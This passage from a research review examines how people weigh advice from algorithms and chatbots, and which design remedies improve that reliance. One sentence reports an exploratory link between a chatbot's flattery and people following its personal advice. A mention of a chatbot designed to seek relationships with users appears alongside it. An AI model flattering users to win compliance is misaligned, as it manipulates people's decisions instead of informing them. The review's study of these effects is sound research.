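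Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. After the task, 27% of participants thought their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% were right. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But they may have formed this belief to justify a decision they had already made.

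The share that passed through was 32% without the explanation and 41% with it, a difference that could be chance. This doesn't contradict the strong effect of conversation in Jones's experiments, because the explanation was one fixed paragraph and couldn't respond to a particular person's doubts.

Advice with bad reasons may be less persuasive than advice with none. Landes and others (2026) varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice (cited in Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026). Similarly, in Jones's fourth experiment, human advisors gained nothing from being right when they explained themselves poorly.

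### Acting on personal advice

In the largest of these trials, most people said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice. The chatbot also gave the control group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it.

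These figures don't show how much the advice influenced people. Like adherence rates at work, they include people who would have done the same thing anyway, and a person can steer a conversation toward advice they already like. The figures also depend on people remembering what they did and reporting it honestly. However, people were more likely to report acting on advice that had surprised them, which suggests they weren't only following their existing plans.

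The stakes seemed to make little difference to whether people followed advice. More than 60% reported following advice that an AI grader had classed as high-stakes, which was not reliably different from the rate for low-stakes advice. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The chatbot's general tendency to agree did not predict whether people followed its advice, although an exploratory analysis found a link between flattery and following advice.

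Personal advice did not improve well-being more than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the personal advice reported greater improvement than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

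Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants could see them, although fewer than one message in a thousand was a concern. Their trial had no control group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It tested a single session with a general-purpose chatbot, which may work differently from a programme designed for mental health.

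Longer use doesn't clearly have a lasting benefit either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations, but this effect faded with repeated use, and their psychological and social health did not improve.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's survey answers, and a third had no personal information. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. But the type of personalisation affected how receptive they were to advice and what they disclosed. Asking an AI for advice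 could also change how willing people said they were to ask other humans.

### Agreeing with the decision or the reasons

Personal advice often has no correct answer, so people may judge a chatbot by whether it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the decision a chatbot recommends from the reasons it gives. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors.

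Suppose someone who puts family first is considering a promotion that would leave less time for their children. An advisor that matches both their decision and their reasons recommends declining because being present is a way of caring. One that matches only the decision recommends declining because this keeps them free for a bigger job later. One that matches only the reasons recommends accepting because the money will help them care for the children.

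When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar dilemma, 40% of their choices went to the one that had agreed with their reasons but not their decision, 31% to the one that had agreed with both, and 29% to the one that had agreed with only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people want advice that offers an alternative but starts from what they care about.

There may be a simpler explanation. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, but someone who values family highly might still want the promotion. That person would then be choosing an advisor that agreed with them about both family and the promotion.

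The preference disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, and no advisor was a clear favourite. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. People who follow a chatbot's advice may therefore still refuse to let it decide. But participants in this study only chose advisors, and Himmelstein and Budescu found that such preferences did not predict how much weight people gave forecasting advice.

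### When a personal AI competes with another advisor

People can now check almost any advice with a chatbot. A financial planner may recommend a sum to save without knowing whether the client will also ask ChatGPT. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models how an advisor should respond. The advisor could be a person or a company's software, and the goal is to get the final decision as close as possible to a target, which may differ from the truth.

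The client combines the available opinions in a weighted average. If the client's own estimate counts as 1, the advisor's counts as A and the personal AI's as P, the final decision is

without the personal AI: (own + A × advisor) / (1 + A)

with the personal AI: (own + A × advisor + P × AI) / (1 + A + P)

Suppose the client's own view, the planner's advice and the AI's advice all count equally, so that A and P are both 1. The client thinks $100 a month is enough, the planner's target is $120 and the AI would suggest $90. If the planner knows that the client won't ask the AI, the best recommendation is $140, because the client will settle halfway between $100 and $140, at $120. The table shows how the possibility of a second opinion changes the best recommendation.

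| Chance that the client asks the AI | Planner's best recommendation | Result if the client doesn't ask | Result if the client asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $140 | $120 | – |
| 50% | $149 | $125 | $113 |
| 100% | $170 | – | $120 |

The planner exaggerates to make up for the client's discounting, and even more to offset the AI. This works perfectly when the planner knows whether the client will use AI. When the planner is unsure, a single recommendation has to cover both cases, so it is too strong for a client who doesn't use AI and too weak for one who does. Wider use of personal AI could therefore make advice less effective at first, then more effective once advisors can assume that everyone uses it.

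The planner exaggerates more as trust in the AI rises, but only up to a point. If there is a 50% chance that the client will ask the AI, the planner exaggerates most when the AI would get about 59% of the total weight. Beyond that, the AI has so much influence that exaggerating achieves little with clients who ask it, while still misleading those who don't.

In the model, clients take the planner's figure at face value. A client who noticed the exaggeration would presumably trust the planner less, which would undermine the strategy. The planner also has to predict the AI's advice, which is easier for a standard question than for one where the AI has the client's history. Liu and Sinchaisri find that unpredictable AI advice adds to the planner's error.

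Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. When participants saw recommendations from both a company's AI and a personal AI, they used both but still gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some people skipped it and others tried but failed. A simple version of the counter-exaggeration reduced but didn't eliminate the average error in people's final forecasts, partly because it didn't account for the weight people gave their own estimates.

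## What helps people weight algorithmic advice better?

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts within narrow limits, and flagging unusual cases helps them see when to depart from its advice. Researchers have studied explanations more than any other remedy, but explanations often make people follow advice more whether it is right or wrong. A remedy works if people follow good advice more and bad advice less, or if their final decisions improve, not merely if they follow advice more often.

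### Right and wrong advice, followed and ignored

Researchers use both of these tests, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. A remedy can pass one and fail the other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) sort cases by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. The table does this for 100 invented yes-or-no recommendations, of which 75 are right. At first, the person follows 60% of all the recommendations and can't tell which are right.

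| | At first | Follows more advice | Chooses better which advice to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 45 | 60 | 54 |
| Right advice, ignored | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong advice, ignored | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Total followed | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 55 | 65 | 73 |

Following more advice raises the number of correct decisions from 55 to 65, but only because the advice is usually right. If just 40 of the 100 recommendations were right, following more of them would lower the number of correct decisions from 48 to 44. Being better at choosing which recommendations to follow helps more, even though the adherence rate stays the same.

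Someone who followed every recommendation would make 75 correct decisions, more than in any column. A remedy can therefore improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the algorithm's. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

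People accept an imperfect model much more readily if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model. That share rose to 76% if they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% if they could overrule half of them.

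The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. A two-percentile adjustment can't do much to correct a typical error of 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to want some say in the forecast more than the power to correct it. The effect isn't specific to algorithms. In a supplementary study, allowing small adjustments raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

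Limiting how much people could adjust forecasts also made the forecasts more accurate. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then picked a method for ten more.

| Method picked for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
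| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

People picked these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors on average. After the first round, people with a limit were about as satisfied as people without one.

These participants had the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so they had no private information to add. But the café manager who knows about a street festival needs to raise a forecast by 50 sandwiches, and a limit of 10 would prevent that. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

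Unlimited overrides can make people more willing to adopt an algorithm but less successful with it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 people played as firms competing in pairs. Both firms sold the same product, and the cheaper one won all the customers. Participants could adopt an algorithm that had learned in simulations to charge 4, the most customers would pay, and to punish a rival's undercutting by temporarily charging 1. About 53% adopted it when they had to hand over all pricing decisions for a whole game, compared with about 82% when they could override its recommendations.

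When both firms adopted the algorithm, each earned 120 points per round if they couldn't override it and about 69 if they could. Participants often set off a punishment by ignoring the recommendation to charge 4, and then often prolonged it by ignoring the recommendation to charge 1. Average market prices across all pairs were also lower when overrides were allowed, so the difference doesn't come only from who chose to adopt the algorithm.

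The overrides hurt the firms but helped their customers, because the algorithm's profits came from high prices. Deviating is also unusually costly in this game because undercutting a rival once can start a price war, whereas a forecaster who changes one prediction by two percentiles affects only that prediction.

### Describing the algorithm

Telling people how accurate an advisor is can make them use its advice more. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgement. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but didn't use advice from those systems more. When the researchers stated each source's accuracy, participants used advice from all three sources more, and used more accurate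 sources more often.

Telling people how accurate an algorithm is doesn't always work. The British GPs hardly responded to figures on the cancer calculator's accuracy. An accuracy rate also describes the algorithm as a whole, so it can bring the average weight someone gives the advice closer to the ideal, but it doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. People can also learn about accuracy from results, as participants in the chatbot experiments did when they saw the correct answers. Zara's managers responded to a benchmark for their own revenue.

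Adding a person to an AI service can make its advice more attractive for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment on investment advice with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The published version concludes that human involvement helped largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing. A bank could therefore also increase the use of bad advice by involving a person.

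Explaining how an algorithm works can backfire if the method sounds too simple. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice but described its source differently. In an experiment from the working paper (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021), 509 people forecast demand for ten products, each from a chart of the previous ten periods. The table shows how they used the advice.

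| What people learned about the method | Weight of advice | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 111 |
| It averages the last ten periods | 0.36 | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 0.56 | 107 |

People who learned that the advice was an average understood the method best but made the least accurate forecasts, even though the average was the best possible forecast for these data. Used alone, it had an error of only 66. People who thought the method too simple for the task gave it less weight, while those who thought it too complex did not. Some may also have felt they had little to gain from the advice because they could average a chart by eye.

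People say they want explanations of algorithmic advice, but an explanation can make them follow it less. In a survey of a class of 450 students, about 95% wanted to know how an algorithm reached its advice. Some of the students then chose which spare parts to stock, with help from an algorithm. Those who received an explanation of its simple method followed it less often, although its solutions were optimal.

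### Flagging the unusual cases

*Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested cues that show people when to depart from an algorithm's advice, which a statement of its accuracy or a description of its method does not do. An algorithm is usually reliable on cases like those it learned from and less so on others. If a model was trained to value houses of 50 to 200 square metres, its estimate for a house of 120 square metres should need little correction, but its estimate for one of 600 may need a lot.

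The researchers found that people adjust an algorithm's predictions by too similar an amount in usual and unusual cases. Participants who faced a mixture of the two ended up 143 to 176% further from the best prediction than those who faced only one kind. People could apparently learn to make either small or large corrections, but had trouble switching between them.

A warning on unusual cases reduced the distance between people's predictions and the best prediction by 35%, and an endorsement on usual cases reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%. These cues address the same problem as the remedies for naïve advice weighting, which helped people see what the algorithm had left out. The cues' success depends on whether people know how to correct a prediction for an unusual case, and whether the system can identify those cases. If it flagged too many, people might start to ignore the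 warnings, as clinicians do with irrelevant alerts.

A cue can also persuade people without informing them. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one of the car's photographs and one of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers picked the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed.

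People followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, even though the AI was no more likely to be right when they did. Seeing them disagree made no difference. Outside the experiment, agreement often suggests that an answer is right, so relying on it may have been reasonable. But a display that makes people more confident when the assessments agree, and no more cautious when they conflict, won't help them catch errors.

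General warnings about AI errors can reduce overuse of AI advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which such warnings made people less likely to take on the AI's biases. Because a general warning doesn't identify which advice is wrong, it could also make people discount advice that is right.

### Choosing when to give advice

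A system can also withhold algorithmic advice that is unlikely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen developed a way to do this when people predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. A person first predicts the risk without seeing the algorithm's prediction. A second model then uses the case details and both predictions to determine whether to show the person the algorithm's prediction.

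Noti and Chen trained this second model on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people. Each example told it whether the algorithm or the person had been closer to the truth, so it learned to recognise cases where people tend to need help. They then tested it with 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 defendants. They scored each prediction as

score = 1 − (outcome − prediction)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0.3 for someone who kept to the terms therefore scores 0.91. The last column of the table counts only cases where the person's first prediction differed from the algorithm's.

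| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Average score | Share of advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In random cases | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the learned model expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The learned model showed the advice in 37% of cases and did slightly better than constant advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on this measure, but people with selective advice beat it on another measure that penalises large errors less heavily. The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how much choosing better when to show the advice could improve results.

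In Noti and Chen's study, people adopted advice more than twice as often when they received it only in some cases, even if those cases were chosen at random, than when they always received it. Among people who received it at random, those who happened to see it less often were more likely to adopt it. The researchers call this a scarcity effect and suggest that people get used to constant advice. Showing advice at random didn't produce the best decisions, however, because it sometimes withheld advice that would have helped.

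Constant advice also changed what people predicted before they saw it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, but people without advice did so in 10.5% of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their others. People who always saw the algorithm's figure almost stopped predicting zero, while people given selective advice still did so in 11.0% of cases.

Selective advice led people to miss more of the defendants who broke their terms. If a predicted risk above 30% counts as high, people with selective advice missed 51% of these defendants, compared with 42% under constant advice. However, they wrongly rated only 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. A court that cares most about preventing crime might prefer constant advice. The participants were members of the public, so judges might respond differently.

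When an AI sometimes withholds advice, the effect on people depends on how expert they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them either every time or only some of the time. The researchers chose at random when the AI would withhold advice and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference came from the experience of having a selective advisor.

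People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from an AI that offered it selectively than from one that offered it constantly, while other people tended to accept less from the selective AI. The self-described experts also found the selective AI less mentally tiring, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions. When they received constant advice, they accepted less of it over time, even though it was always sound. Less confident people may miss the help when it is absent, so a selective AI could make them discount the advice they do receive.

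### Explanations and deciding first

Explanations usually don't help people catch errors, though they should. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance and that adding explanations didn't improve it further. In their own car experiment, explanations improved decisions by making people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. This helped only because the AI was right 75% of the time, as in the middle column of the invented example.

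Explanations work better when they make the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. If an AI warns that a contract has no termination clause and lists the clauses it does have, a reader can check the claim in a minute. A paragraph about why such clauses matter may sound convincing but doesn't help the reader check whether one is missing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while showing sources encouraged people to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

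Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. These designs, called "cognitive forcing functions", may ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or to consider why the AI might be wrong. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduce overreliance more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept advice unchecked.

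People also dislike these designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that people often found the versions that reduced overreliance most to be frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The designs also take time. If a clerk handles 200 cases a day and needs 30 seconds to form a first answer to each, deciding before seeing the advice takes 100 minutes a day. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people weigh whether mental effort is worth it, so they may enter a careless first answer just to reach the advice.

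People might underuse algorithmic advice more when they answer before seeing it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who saw the model's forecast before giving their own ended up 8.2 percentiles from it on average, while people who never saw it were 18.7 away. This difference corresponds to a weight of about 0.56 on the model's forecast, well above the 0.39 typical of experiments in which people answer first. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that seeing good advice early can help people who would otherwise stick to their own answer.

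Deciding before seeing advice does not keep people's judgement independent for long. Noti and Chen's participants always made a prediction before they saw any advice, but those who received constant advice still came to imitate the algorithm.

### Matching the remedy to the mistake

A remedy for people who ignore good advice can make things worse for people who follow bad advice, and vice versa. The risks in the table are partly inferences, because few of these experiments measured underuse and overuse separately.

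| Remedy | Mistake it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small, limited adjustments | Underuse | Prevents large corrections that private information would justify |
| Unlimited overrides | Refusal to adopt the algorithm | Underuse of its individual recommendations |
| Stating the accuracy rate | Underuse of a good advisor | Overuse in the cases where that advisor is wrong |
| Describing the method | Underuse, if the method sounds sophisticated | More underuse, if it sounds simple |
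| Flags on usual and unusual cases | Both | Alert fatigue, if there are too many warnings |
| General warnings about errors | Overuse | Underuse of good advice |
| Selective advice | Underuse by confident people | Underuse by less confident people |
| Explanations that are hard to check | Underuse | Overuse |
| Deciding first | Overuse | Underuse, delay and frustration |

The same person often trusts an algorithm too little in some cases and too much in others, as the café manager did. Persuading the manager to trust the algorithm more would improve the forecast for an ordinary week but worsen the forecast for the festival week, and a general warning would do the opposite. Only a remedy that treats the two weeks differently, such as a flag on the festival week, can improve both forecasts.
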